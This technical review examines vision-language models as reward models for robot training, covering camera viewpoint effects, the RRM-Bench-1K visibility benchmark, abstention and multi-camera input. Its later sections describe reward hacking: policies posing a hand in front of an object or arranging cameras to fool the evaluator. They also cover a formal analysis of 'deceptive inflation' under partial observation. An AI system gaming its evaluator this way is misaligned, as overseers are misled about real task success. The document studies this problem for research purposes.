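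Training used only 500 pictures and took about two hours. Zhou and colleagues then discarded the viewpoint copy and the decoder and used the scene copy for rewards. They also used a method related to goal-baseline regularization, in which a line between a start picture and a goal picture helps measure progress.

Two experiments tested the effect of the camera. The first replayed a successful execution and switched cameras at random every five steps. The reward from ordinary CLIP jumped with each switch, while the reward from the tuned version stayed fairly steady and followed progress on the task. The second trained policies to press a button and open a drawer, with the reward camera in one of three positions. Success rates were high for all three. The policies received the simulator's state instead of pictures, so the camera could affect them only through the reward.

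The results appear as curves without exact figures, and the comparison of the three camera positions doesn't include ordinary CLIP. Perhaps these two tasks are easy enough to learn from any of them anyway, especially since the policy also received a signal when it succeeded.

Policies learned worse when Zhou and colleagues left out the tuning, and much worse on a second simulator with a different robot. But leaving it out removes two benefits at once, because the tuning makes CLIP less sensitive to the camera and also teaches it to match robot pictures with task sentences, which it had done poorly before. Tuning CLIP with the same sentences on pictures from a single camera would show how much of the gain comes from lower sensitivity to the camera.

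Ignoring the viewpoint is also the wrong goal when a view hides the outcome. The training pushes the model to represent a finished stack similarly whether the camera sees it clearly or the arm blocks the cubes. But a failed stack may look exactly the same from the blocked camera, and no tuning can recover evidence that the image lacks. Tu and colleagues point out that two views can agree without either showing the evidence.

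## Wrist, first-person and external cameras compared

Many robot arms have a wrist camera near the gripper and an external camera that films the whole workspace. In Tu and colleagues' tests on a real arm, the choice between them hardly mattered after fine-tuning. Two tests of general-purpose VLMs without fine-tuning found clear but opposite differences. In *ROVER*, the models judged progress best from the wrist camera, while in *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) got better results from the external camera. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival laboratories.

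### Judging recorded videos of kitchen tasks

*ROVER* uses RoboCasa, a simulator of home kitchens. The team inserted stretches of random actions into human demonstrations of 27 tasks, producing 543 videos that range from near-expert work to complete failure. They compared three ways of asking a VLM, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate progress. Ma and colleagues' method shuffles the frames, and a second method gives the model the same frames in order. ROVER's own method breaks the task into subtasks and gives the model only three frames at a time: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the new one.

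All three methods did best with the wrist camera. With fixed cameras to the left or right of the robot, the correlation between predicted and true progress fell, and the model made more false statements about the scene. According to the paper, this was probably because something sometimes blocked the side cameras' view of the object or the gripper. The paper shows these results as bar charts without printing the values.

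Occlusion is a plausible explanation for the side cameras' poor results in a kitchen, but the team did not test it. The side cameras stood far enough away to show the whole arm, so a cup or a stove knob also covered fewer pixels. A simulator can separate the two effects because it can compute when an object is visible. If the side cameras did just as badly on frames with a clear view, the cause would be the small size of the objects, not occlusion.

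The definition of true progress may also favour the wrist camera. For each subtask, it combines two distances,

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\, y_t^{\text{grip}} + \beta\, y_t^{\text{goal}} ,$$

where $y_t^{\text{grip}}$ adds up the distances between points on the gripper and the points on the object that they should touch, and $y_t^{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from where it has to go. The team set the weight $\beta$ by hand for each subtask. A smaller $y_t$ means more progress, with a correction for necessary detours, and all subtasks count equally. When the robot has to pick up a cup and put it in the sink, picking it up therefore makes up half of the progress scale. Much of that half can depend on the gap between the fingers and the cup, which the wrist camera films from close up.

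The rate of false statements could be biased in the same direction. GPT-4.5 compared the description of each frame with the simulator's records and flagged contradictions, agreeing with human judgement on 97.5% of 200 examples. A close-up gives the model less to mention, and a shorter list of claims has fewer chances to include a false one. The paper also measures how often a description contains something true and nothing false, but doesn't break that figure down by camera.

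Outside the simulator, a wrist camera doesn't guarantee good scores. On recordings from a Sawyer arm's wrist camera, ROVER's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with elapsed time, compared with 0.82 on the RT-1 demonstrations. The tasks in these datasets also differ, so the camera may not be the cause.

### Rewarding a policy at a table

Schroeder and colleagues compared cameras to find the best prompt for GPT-5 and Gemini, which they were testing against their reward model, SOLE-R1. They used ten simple tasks from Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm works at a table. At each step, the VLM received pictures, the task sentence and its previous estimate, and returned a new progress percentage, which the training program turned into the reward. The policies started from random actions and had no other reward. They received both camera views as input, so changing the pictures in the VLM's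 prompt affected learning only through the reward.

The policies succeeded most often when the VLM received only the external view from the current and previous steps. Success was lower with the wrist view, with both views together, and with a longer history that included the first step. These results, too, appear only as a bar chart. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the gripper often blocks the wrist camera or fills its picture. They therefore gave GPT-5 and Gemini only the external view in their other experiments.

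Occlusion can explain why the wrist view did worse than the external view. It can't explain why both views together did worse than the external view alone, because adding a picture doesn't remove any evidence. The models must have misinterpreted the images or relied on irrelevant parts of them. On a real arm, GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes reported several robots when a combined picture showed one robot from two cameras.

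*Learning Multi-View Spatial Reasoning from Cross-View Relations* (2026) reports that VLMs in general do well on single images but lack the ability to reason across views of the same scene. Its remedy is a training set of 100,000 examples built from real images. Some examples require the model to find the same point in several images, and others require it to identify which camera took an image.

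The prompt's wording may also have contributed. Schroeder and colleagues print a GPT-5 prompt that mentions multiple camera views but doesn't identify them. SOLE-R1's prompt labels the top views as external and the bottom views as wrist. If the two-view prompts for GPT-5 lacked such labels, adding them might have helped.

SOLE-R1 receives both views and reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, far more than GPT-5 or Gemini. The paper has no single-view version of SOLE-R1, so this result doesn't show that two views are better than one for a specialised model.

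### Moving a cup from the counter to the sink

In a pick-and-place task, neither the wrist camera nor the external camera is best at every stage. Suppose a robot has to move a cup from the counter to the sink. The wrist camera points down past the fingers, and the external camera stands to one side of the robot. The stages below roughly follow those that *ROVER* uses to grade such tasks.

| Stage | What decides it | Wrist camera | External camera | Better view |
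|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | The gripper gets closer to the cup | The cup grows in the picture, but may be out of view at first | Shows both, though a gripper in front of the cup can appear to be next to it | External at first, then wrist |
| Grasp | The fingers close around the cup | Shows the fingers and the rim from close up | The hand or arm may hide the fingers | Wrist |
| Lift | The cup leaves the counter | The cup stays still in the picture while the counter recedes | The cup visibly rises | External |
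| Carry | The cup stays in the gripper and moves towards the sink | Shows the grip, but perhaps not the sink | Shows the direction of movement | Both needed |
| Lower | The cup is over the sink, not the rim | The cup may cover the sink | Shows the cup near the sink, with some uncertainty about depth | External, or both |
| Release | The cup rests in the sink and the gripper is open | Shows the open fingers and, once the hand withdraws, the inside of the sink | The wall of the sink may hide the cup | Wrist |

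The lift is the least obvious case because a held cup moves with the wrist camera. Its position and size in the picture stay the same, and only the background changes. If the camera starts 15 centimetres above the counter and rises by 5, the pattern on the counter shrinks in the picture to $15/20 = 75\%$ of its former size. If the cup has slipped out of the fingers, it stays behind and shrinks too.

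A model can distinguish a successful lift from a slip using two wrist-camera frames if it compares the cup with the counter. A single wrist frame is much less useful, because a cup in the gripper looks nearly the same just above the counter as on it. One frame from a side camera is usually enough to show a gap under the cup.

Earlier frames can help at the release. If the external camera showed the cup going down into the sink and the gripper coming up empty, the cup is probably in the sink, even though the wall now hides it. The cup could still have tipped over, and only a view from above would show that.

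### Why both findings can be right

The two tests involved different kinds of task. In *ROVER*, ten of the 27 tasks are single pick-and-place tasks, and all five of the longer ones also require the robot to grasp something. Many of these tasks end inside a cabinet, a microwave or a sink, whose walls can block a side camera. None of the 16 Meta-World tasks that Schroeder and colleagues list in their main experiments requires the robot to pick anything up. The robot opens a window, for example, or slides a puck into a net. The outcome of such tasks is a large movement in the open, which an external camera shows well.

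The measures also capture different things. Suppose true progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, and a model's scores match it perfectly up to 0.5, while the robot picks up the cup. The model then loses track of the sink and keeps returning 0.5. Its scores still have a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with true progress, which would be an excellent result in a test on recorded video. Used as a reward, they would train the policy to grasp the cup but not to move it to the sink.

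Perhaps the most important difference is that a policy in training can move the wrist camera. In the reward formula from the first section, the viewing conditions $v$ then depend on the state $s$, which includes the position of the arm:

$$r = F\big(l, \psi(s, v(s))\big).$$

With a wrist camera, a policy can raise its score by changing the view without moving the object. For instance, it might tilt the gripper until the cup appears to be between the fingers. An external camera gives it fewer ways to do this, though the arm can still block the view. Schroeder and colleagues report that policies learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that GPT-5 or Gemini confidently reported success.

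This could make the wrist camera better on recorded video but worse for training. For example, across 1,000 recorded moments, the wrist view might lead to 10 scores that are 0.9 too high and the external view to 150 scores that are 0.3 too low, with all other scores correct. The MAE would be 0.009 for the wrist view and 0.045 for the external view. But a policy that learns to recreate one of the 10 overscored moments can collect a false reward at every step, whereas scores that are sometimes too low may only slow learning.

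The papers also used different VLMs and gave them different amounts of history. The best Meta-World prompt gave GPT-5 and Gemini only the current and previous steps. The models in *ROVER* also received at least one earlier frame, which could show where the goal was before the wrist camera turned away from it. But adding the first step to the Meta-World prompts didn't help.

Running both tests on the same tasks with the same VLM could separate these explanations. If the wrist view did better on recorded videos but worse when policies trained on it, the policy's control over the camera would be a likely cause. If one camera did better in both tests on kitchen tasks and the other did better in both on Meta-World tasks, the type of task would matter more.

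### First-person video of people

A robot's wrist camera is often called its first-person view, but it differs from a camera on a person's head. A head camera usually shows both hands and the area around them, and it can turn independently of the hands. In some ways, a head camera is more like the external camera Schroeder and colleagues used with their real arm, which looks over the robot's shoulder.

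Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence on first-person human video in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter VLM, to answer questions such as whether the robot had successfully inserted a gear. The model received clips of eight frames, one per second. They tested it in a simulated playroom, on a real robot and on videos of people. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%.

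#### New tasks in a simulated playroom

In the playroom, the fine-tuned Flamingo did about as well as a specialised detector on familiar tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new episodes, compared with 80.6% for the detector, and 85.0% on episodes from new agents, compared with 85.4%. People reached only about 88% because they sometimes disagreed.

On entirely new tasks, Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the specialised detector to 49.9%. These tests changed the agents and instructions but not the camera or graphics, so they measure the detectors' performance on new tasks rather than new views.

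#### A new camera on a real robot

The real-robot test did change the camera view. A robot arm inserted gears into a basket or removed them. Du and colleagues trained the detectors on pictures from the front of the basket and tested them on pictures from the back. The specialised detectors were small image networks, one for each of the six tasks, while a single Flamingo model handled all six.

| Task | Specialised, front | Specialised, back | Flamingo, front | Flamingo, back |
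|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 98.0% | 78.0% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Insert medium gear | 98.4% | 53.1% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Insert large gear | 99.1% | 50.9% | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Remove small gear | 97.3% | 85.8% | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| Remove medium gear | 98.7% | 53.8% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Remove large gear | 98.4% | 72.8% | 87.2% | 79.4% |

On average, moving to the back camera lowered the accuracy of the specialised detectors by about 33 percentage points and that of Flamingo by about 6. For the medium and large gears, the specialised insertion detectors performed close to chance, while Flamingo got about 90% right from the same camera. The evidence must therefore have been visible in most episodes, and the specialised detectors misread it.

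Du and colleagues credit Flamingo's varied pretraining, which is plausible, but Flamingo also had the advantage of judging short clips, while the specialised detectors judged single frames. The front-camera results include training episodes, so part of each drop may come from unfamiliar episodes rather than the new angle.

The team also used the detectors to select demonstrations for a policy to imitate. When inserting the large gear, the policy succeeded in 33% of 100 attempts with demonstrations selected using the specialised detector and in 30% with those selected using Flamingo, so the specialised detector's higher accuracy from the front camera made little difference. The team did not repeat this test with the back camera, from which the specialised detector was no better than guessing.

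#### Everyday actions from a worn camera

For human video, Du and colleagues used Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings of everyday activities such as washing dishes and gardening. Its annotators had marked the moment when an object's state began to change permanently. Du and colleagues counted a clip as a success if it reached this moment and as a failure if it stopped earlier.

Without fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 50%, and four examples in the prompt raised this only to 52%. After fine-tuning, it scored 99% on the training videos but only 62% on new ones.

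The low score on new videos may be due to their new actions and unfamiliar places rather than the first-person view. Flamingo's 59.3% on new playroom tasks was about as low. Du and colleagues report no human accuracy for the Ego4D clips, so it is unclear how often hands or poor framing hid the evidence.

The result has limited relevance to robots because the failed clips are the early parts of actions that succeeded. The detector only has to tell an unfinished action from a finished one. A robot's reward model also has to recognise when a cup has slipped or landed in the wrong place.

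These figures come from a model that is small by today's standards. First-person video has since been used for progress estimation as well as success detection. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) takes demonstrations from simulated household tasks and from a part of Ego4D with start and end times for 48,000 tasks. These times are enough to produce progress labels like Robometer's, with the same weakness during pauses.

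#### From a person's view to a robot's

If a reward model trained on this video is then used with a robot's external camera, at least two things change at once. A gripper replaces the human hands, and the camera no longer follows the action. People tend to look at what they are doing, so a head camera often keeps the important object near the middle of the picture. A fixed camera keeps filming the same area even when the robot's arm blocks the object.

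A useful test would vary the body (human or robot) and the camera position separately. Researchers could film people with a head camera and an external camera at the same time, then film a robot doing the same tasks with cameras in similar positions. A reward model trained only on the people's head-camera videos would score all four kinds of recording.

If the model's accuracy fell for people filmed by an external camera, the viewpoint would be responsible. If it fell only for the robot, the problem would be the robot's unfamiliar body or the way it moves. The recordings should include real failures, and people should check whether each view shows the outcome.

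## Hidden evidence on real robots: the RRM-Bench-1K visibility tests

Measuring how much a poor view distorts a reward requires checking what each camera showed. Liang and colleagues did this for real robots in RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark that accompanies their 2026 survey. It has 1,117 videos of 52 tasks on five types of robot, with up to three cameras per execution. They used it to test 27 evaluators, including specialised robot reward models and general-purpose VLMs.

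In one successful run, the robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose VLM from Anthropic, scored the finished task 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. PRIMO-R1, a robot reward model, scored it 1.00 and 0.33.

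### Labelling the task and the view separately

The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform where learned policies attempt standard tasks with physical robots. The policies' failures were not staged. Annotators marked events in each execution, such as a completed placement, a drop or the loss of earlier progress. A program then turned these events into a progress label that can fall as well as rise.

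The annotators based the progress label on whichever cameras showed the decisive moment, so the bottle opener is labelled as placed even in the wrist camera's video. They also labelled each view by how much it showed.

| Label | Evidence in this view | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| V | Sufficient to judge the task | 715 |
| P | Partial | 374 |
| X | Insufficient | 28 |

Of the 1,117 single views, 402 (36%) therefore lacked full evidence. This share depends on where one platform places its cameras. The views also come from fewer than 1,117 executions, because each camera counts as its own video and some videos are used to judge only part of a task.

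The labels help separate the two kinds of error. If a model misjudges a video labeled sufficient, it has misread the evidence. With a partial view, the error could be either kind, because the label covers the whole video and doesn't specify which moments are hidden.

### The same moments from a better and a worse camera

For 347 of the videos with reduced evidence, the benchmark also has a sufficient view of the same execution. The paired test divides both videos into one-second steps and scores only the steps in which true progress rises or falls. Both videos share the same steps and labels, so only the camera differs.

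The table shows Macro-F1 for ten of the 26 evaluators in this test. The general-purpose VLMs (Claude and GPT) received all the frames in order and returned a completion percentage for each.

| Model | Sufficient view | Reduced view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.588 | 0.561 | −0.027 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
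| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 | −0.068 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.551 | 0.511 | −0.040 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-4B | 0.514 | 0.452 | −0.062 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 | −0.129 |
| LRM-8B (progress output) | 0.158 | 0.215 | +0.057 |

The score fell for 24 of the 26 evaluators, and for 15 of them it fell by at least 0.04. RynnValue-8B, which estimates the seconds left until the task is complete, had one of the two largest drops.

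#### Why a level score can be a bad sign

SOLE-R1's score barely changed between the two sets of cameras, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because the score of the program that always answers "rising" wouldn't change at all. With either set, SOLE-R1 scored only slightly above the 0.47 that this program gets on the full benchmark. When SOLE-R1 reported a fall, progress had really fallen about one time in seven, while falls reported at random would be right about one time in ten.

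LRM-8B is a clearer example. Its progress output stayed the same in 73% of all steps, so its performance could drop only slightly when the view got worse. RynnValue-8B's performance dropped more because it had made better use of the good view.

Still, SOLE-R1 did better than RynnValue-8B from the reduced views, so it may be the better choice when the camera view is poor. The test also put SOLE-R1 at a disadvantage, because the model is designed to receive an external view and a wrist view together.

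#### What the drop includes

The average drop probably understates the effect of hiding a decisive moment, because all but six of the 347 reduced views are partial. Suppose a model gets 80% of the steps right when it can see the evidence and 50% when it can't, and a partial view hides a quarter of the steps. Its overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 72.5%, although its accuracy on the hidden steps falls by 30 points.

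Some of the drop may come from the second camera's different angle and distance, which may be less familiar to a model, rather than from missing evidence. Comparing two sufficient views of the same execution would show how much these differences alone change the scores. The benchmark already has clips in which all three views are sufficient, so this comparison would need no new recordings.

Part of the drop may also be caution, since Macro-F1 penalises a model for leaving its score unchanged while the evidence is hidden.

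Even with a sufficient view, no evaluator in the paired test scored above 0.618. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.061 lower with the reduced view, and its sufficient-view score was 0.382 below perfect. A perfect score may be unrealistic at one-second resolution, but misread evidence looks like a larger problem on this benchmark than hidden evidence, and a better camera position would not fix most of the misreading.

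### What extra cameras recover

When one camera misses the evidence, another may have it. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, built a reward model around this idea. It compares the robot's situation before and after a step, using pictures from several synchronised cameras, and returns a number called a *hop*. With $\Phi$ for progress, the hop is

$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}}-\Phi_{\text{before}}}{1-\Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if progress rises or stays the same,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}}-\Phi_{\text{before}}}{\Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it falls.}\end{cases}$$

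Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.5. Falling from 0.4 to 0.2 loses half of the progress the robot had made, so the hop is −0.5.

Tan and colleagues tested the eight-billion-parameter version on 180 real executions of stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desktop, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 151 correctly (83.9%) with a single view and 167 (92.8%) with several. The researchers attribute the gain to occlusion, for example when a hand covers the block, but they had no labels for what each camera showed.

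RRM-Bench-1K has those labels. For the multi-camera test, Liang and colleagues put each video's own camera in the model's primary slot and the other cameras from the same execution in the remaining slots. The table shows Macro-F1 for five models on the full benchmark.

| Model | One camera | Several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-4B | 0.483 | 0.569 |
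| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-8B | 0.476 | 0.563 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.541 | 0.524 |

Clips with three synchronised cameras provide the strongest evidence that the extra views recover hidden information. On these clips, all four Robo-Dopamine models and SOLE-R1 did better with a reduced primary view plus the two other views than with a sufficient view alone.

Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain comes from the single-camera test, which filled all three of the model's camera slots with the same picture. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one slot for a head or external camera and one for each wrist, with the slots of missing cameras padded and masked. Three copies of one picture are therefore an unusual input, and the single-camera scores may be too low. The gains also appeared when the primary view was already sufficient, so recovered evidence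 can't explain all of them.

#### Tiled and separate pictures

Flora-Rewarder received its views tiled into one picture, as its documentation specifies, and did not benefit overall from the extra views. Its Macro-F1 fell by 0.034 when the primary view was sufficient, stayed about the same when it was partial, and rose when it was insufficient. The extra views may have supplied missing evidence while tiling lowered performance, perhaps because each view got fewer pixels. Giving Flora-Rewarder the same views as separate pictures would test this, although it might need retraining to use them.

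General-purpose VLMs can also combine separate pictures, at least with one kind of prompt. When GPT-6.1 Sol was prompted to compare the moments before and after each step, its Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 with the main view to 0.727 with all three views. That was 0.048 higher than a majority vote over the three single views, so the model did more than average out its errors. It gained almost as much (0.086) on clips in which all three views were sufficient, where the extra views mainly helped it read evidence that was already visible.

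When GPT-6.1 Sol and three other VLMs scored the whole sequence at once, the majority vote beat the joint input for all four. GPT-5 also did worse with two views than with one in Schroeder and colleagues' experiments. Liang and colleagues told the models in both prompts that pictures under the same label showed the same moment, so confusion about timing probably doesn't explain their result. Perhaps three pictures per second of video add up to too many for the models to keep track of, whereas comparing two moments involves only six.

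#### Swapping the primary camera

Liang and colleagues also changed which camera filled the primary slot in 18 clips, while still giving the model the same views of the same execution. They ran the original arrangement twice because some models give slightly different answers each time.

For all seven multi-camera reward models, the share of steps with the same predicted direction was 10 to 49 percentage points lower after the swap than after a plain rerun.

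The swap changes neither the task nor the set of pictures, so any difference in reward comes from how the pictures are arranged. For Robo-Dopamine, a swap can put a wrist picture in the slot meant for an external camera, and the model might be more stable if every camera stayed in its proper slot. The test shows that the two arrangements give different results, but not which is more accurate. A robot's reward could therefore change if two cameras were connected the wrong way round.

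### When no view shows the task

A reward model can't rely on extra cameras if they all miss the decisive moment, or if the robot has only one camera. It should then report that the evidence is inconclusive, but none of the evaluators in the benchmark had an output for this.

Liang and colleagues looked at the models' scores on 22 videos that show no evidence of the task. These videos contain 194 scored steps, and true progress rose in 182 of them. When comparing the images from before and after each step, six of the seven general-purpose VLMs reported a rise in 55% to 99% of the steps.

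This apparent optimism is largely a result of the prompt, which asked for a "forced binary direction judgment". It told the models to pick the better-supported direction even if the evidence was ambiguous, and it allowed neither an answer of unchanged progress nor abstention. Progress rises in most steps of a robot video, so "rise" is the best guess for a model that can see nothing useful. Always answering "rise" would have been right 94% of the time.

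The results with the other prompt support this reading. When the same VLMs scored the whole sequence and could repeat a number, their scores stayed nearly constant, rising in at most 7.2% of steps. The pair prompt therefore gives little evidence about whether these models can recognise a useless view. A fairer test would add "cannot tell" as a third answer and use the same prompt on sufficient views, to catch models that choose that answer too often.

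Three specialised models, Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, gave rising scores in 60% to 66% of the steps without a forced choice. This is more worrying, though the test considers only the direction of a change, not its size. Flora-Rewarder's score is a probability-weighted average of five grades, so it rarely stays exactly the same, and even a tiny increase counts as progress.

A constant score isn't a safe substitute for abstention either. Keeping the score at 0.6 is reasonable if the camera loses sight of the task at 60% completion, but if the camera never saw the task, the score may stay near 0 while the robot finishes it. The training program has no way to distinguish a low score caused by lack of progress from one caused by lack of visibility.

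### What "unanswerable" means in ProgressLM

One existing reward model can output "n/a" instead of a score. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter VLM to estimate progress from a single picture and a demonstration. The demonstration is either a series of pictures or a list of written steps, with a percentage for each stage. The model should output "n/a" if it can't match the picture to any stage.

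To create pictures for which this reply is correct, Zhang and colleagues edited real ones with an image editor. They recoloured, replaced, hid or removed an important object. People then checked the results and kept 23.5%. For written demonstrations, the team changed the object's name instead. In one example, a blue block is stacked on a pink one in the demonstration, but the robot in the picture is holding a white block.

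Most of the 14 VLMs tested, including several of the larger ones, still gave a percentage when the evidence was hidden. ProgressLM recognised these cases much more consistently.

The "n/a" reply therefore covers pictures that don't match the demonstration, but not a correct execution that the camera doesn't show. Hiding an object with an image editor is similar, but the edit was meant to make the picture violate the instruction. A cup hidden behind the robot's arm doesn't violate the instruction, and the robot may be about to finish the task.

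A training program should also respond differently in the two cases, but it can't determine which response is right from a single "n/a". If the robot has picked up the wrong object, the reward should be low. If the arm is blocking the view, the program should use another camera or wait for the next frame.

The camera's position also affected how often ProgressLM refused to answer. On pictures that the benchmark counts as answerable, the model's final version replied "n/a" to 0.1% of those taken from the same viewpoint as the demonstration and 11.7% of those taken from a different one. Some of the extra refusals may be mistakes caused by an unfamiliar angle, but others may be sensible because the second camera might not have shown the object. Labels like those in RRM-Bench-1K would distinguish the mistaken refusals from the sensible ones.

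#### Holding the score instead

Robo-Dopamine handles doubt in a different way. It estimates progress once by comparing the current state with the start of the task ($\Phi_F$) and once by comparing it with the goal ($\Phi_B$). An optional check turns the disagreement between them into a weight,

$$w = \exp\!\left[-\alpha\left(\frac{|\Phi_B-\Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is their average and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. If the two agree, $w$ is close to 1 and the model updates its progress estimate. If they disagree strongly, $w$ is close to 0 and the model keeps the previous estimate.

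Keeping the previous estimate makes sense when a camera is blocked, but Tan and colleagues designed the check for unfamiliar situations, in which the two estimates tend to diverge. When the current pictures hide the outcome, the two estimates can agree on a wrong answer because both rely on those pictures. Liang and colleagues used a plain average of Robo-Dopamine's estimates, so their results don't show whether the check would have helped.

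Xu and colleagues trained the successor to handle occlusion directly. They edited successful recordings so that something partly covered the scene, and trained the model to treat the edited picture as showing the same progress as the original. This should make it less likely to lower the score just because an object has disappeared from view. However, the model outputs zero for "same progress" and has no separate output for uncertainty. If a cup falls over behind the obstacle, a model that has learned to ignore obstacles may still output zero.

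### Larger checkpoints

Rocamonde and colleagues had hoped that larger models would overcome most of the problems with CLIP rewards. RRM-Bench-1K includes four series of reward models, each in two sizes. Going from the smaller to the larger version changed Macro-F1 by between −0.007 and +0.027. The last column compares how much performance each version lost in the paired test when the view got worse.

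| Series | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Macro-F1, smaller → larger | Loss from reduced view, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 2 → 8 | 0.352 → 0.374 | 0.026 → 0.008 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM | 3 → 8 | 0.384 → 0.411 | 0.043 → 0.054 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0 | 4 → 8 | 0.483 → 0.476 | 0.062 → 0.057 |
| RynnValue | 4 → 8 | 0.509 → 0.511 | 0.122 → 0.129 |

The larger version lost less in two series and more in the other two. Only VLAC shows a sizeable improvement, and both of its versions scored well below the program that always answers "rising".

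Other changes made more difference. The new four-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine scored 0.099 higher than the old three-billion-parameter version, and adding cameras raised the new version's score by another 0.086. Liang and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't close the gaps, and point to training data, prompts and camera input instead.

That conclusion is reasonable for these reward models, but the comparison covers at most a fourfold increase in size and stops at eight billion parameters. The benefit of size can also appear suddenly, as it did with the kneeling humanoid. A larger model may need more varied training data before its size helps, especially data with real failures and blocked views.

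General-purpose VLMs allow a rough comparison across a wider range of capability, though their developers don't publish their sizes and the models differ in other ways too. Among Anthropic's three models, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell the most in the paired test, by 0.061, compared with 0.019 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.024 for Claude Haiku 5.5. But Opus still scored higher with the reduced views (0.557) than Sonnet (0.493) or Haiku (0.393) did with the sufficient views.

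## Policies trained on a reward that cannot see everything

During training, a policy's movements determine which images the reward model scores, and the policy learns to repeat the movements that score well. If the model mistakenly gives high scores to one kind of failure, the mistake may affect only one in a hundred of a benchmark's fixed recordings, but in training that failure can become much of what the robot does.

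The best-known example involved human judges, not a VLM. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a project in which people watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to their choices, trained a policy on it and kept showing them new pairs. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera.

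A policy can find this trick by trial and error. Holding a hand in the right place requires no contact with the object, so random movements will probably produce it long before they produce a grasp.

The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth more easily. Such lines help when the judges can see both the hand and the object but can't tell which is nearer, though they can't help if the hand covers the object completely.

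### Feedback from an incomplete view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what this kind of training leads to. In their model, a person compares executions but receives only observations, such as camera images, while the policy has access to the full state. From the observations $o(s)$ of an execution $s$, the person forms a belief $B$ about what really happened. If $G$ is the true return, the return the person expects is

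$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s') .$$

Averaging over the executions that a policy $\pi$ produces gives its true return $J(\pi)$ and its apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

The result rests on several assumptions. The same state always produces the same observation. The person tends to prefer the execution with the higher expected return, more reliably when the difference is larger. The learning program has unlimited comparisons and is designed as if the person had seen everything. Under these assumptions, training favours the policy with the highest apparent return.

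For an execution with true return $G$ and apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}$, the overestimate is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimate is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparison with a truly optimal policy. *Deceptive inflation* means a larger average overestimate and a higher apparent return. *Overjustification* means a smaller average underestimate and a lower true return, so the policy gives up true return to look better. They prove that a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal.

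The reason is visible in one equation. With bars for averages over a policy's executions,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) .$$

Switching from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, so the overestimate must have grown or the underestimate must have shrunk.

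Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts to grasp a cube, and a held cube is worth 1. From the only camera, a real grasp looks the same as a hand merely in front of the cube, and the evaluator assigns probability $p$ to such an image showing a real grasp. The robot can also turn a held cube towards the camera to remove all doubt, but the lost time reduces the value to 0.9.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return, $p = 0.8$ | Apparent return, $p = 0.3$ |
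|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cube | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Hold the hand in front of it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Grasp it and turn it towards the camera | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With a trusting evaluator, the robot learns to pose, which is deceptive inflation and achieves nothing. It learns to show the cube if the evaluator is sceptical, which is overjustification and loses only 0.06. The evaluator never rates plain grasping highest when $p$ is above zero, because grasping produces the ambiguous picture in 60% of attempts, while posing produces it every time.

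Lang and colleagues proved this for human feedback, but the equation holds for any score computed from images, including a VLM's, as long as the score is on the same scale as the true return. The equation doesn't predict how large the errors will be, or whether a policy will find the best-looking behaviour in practice.

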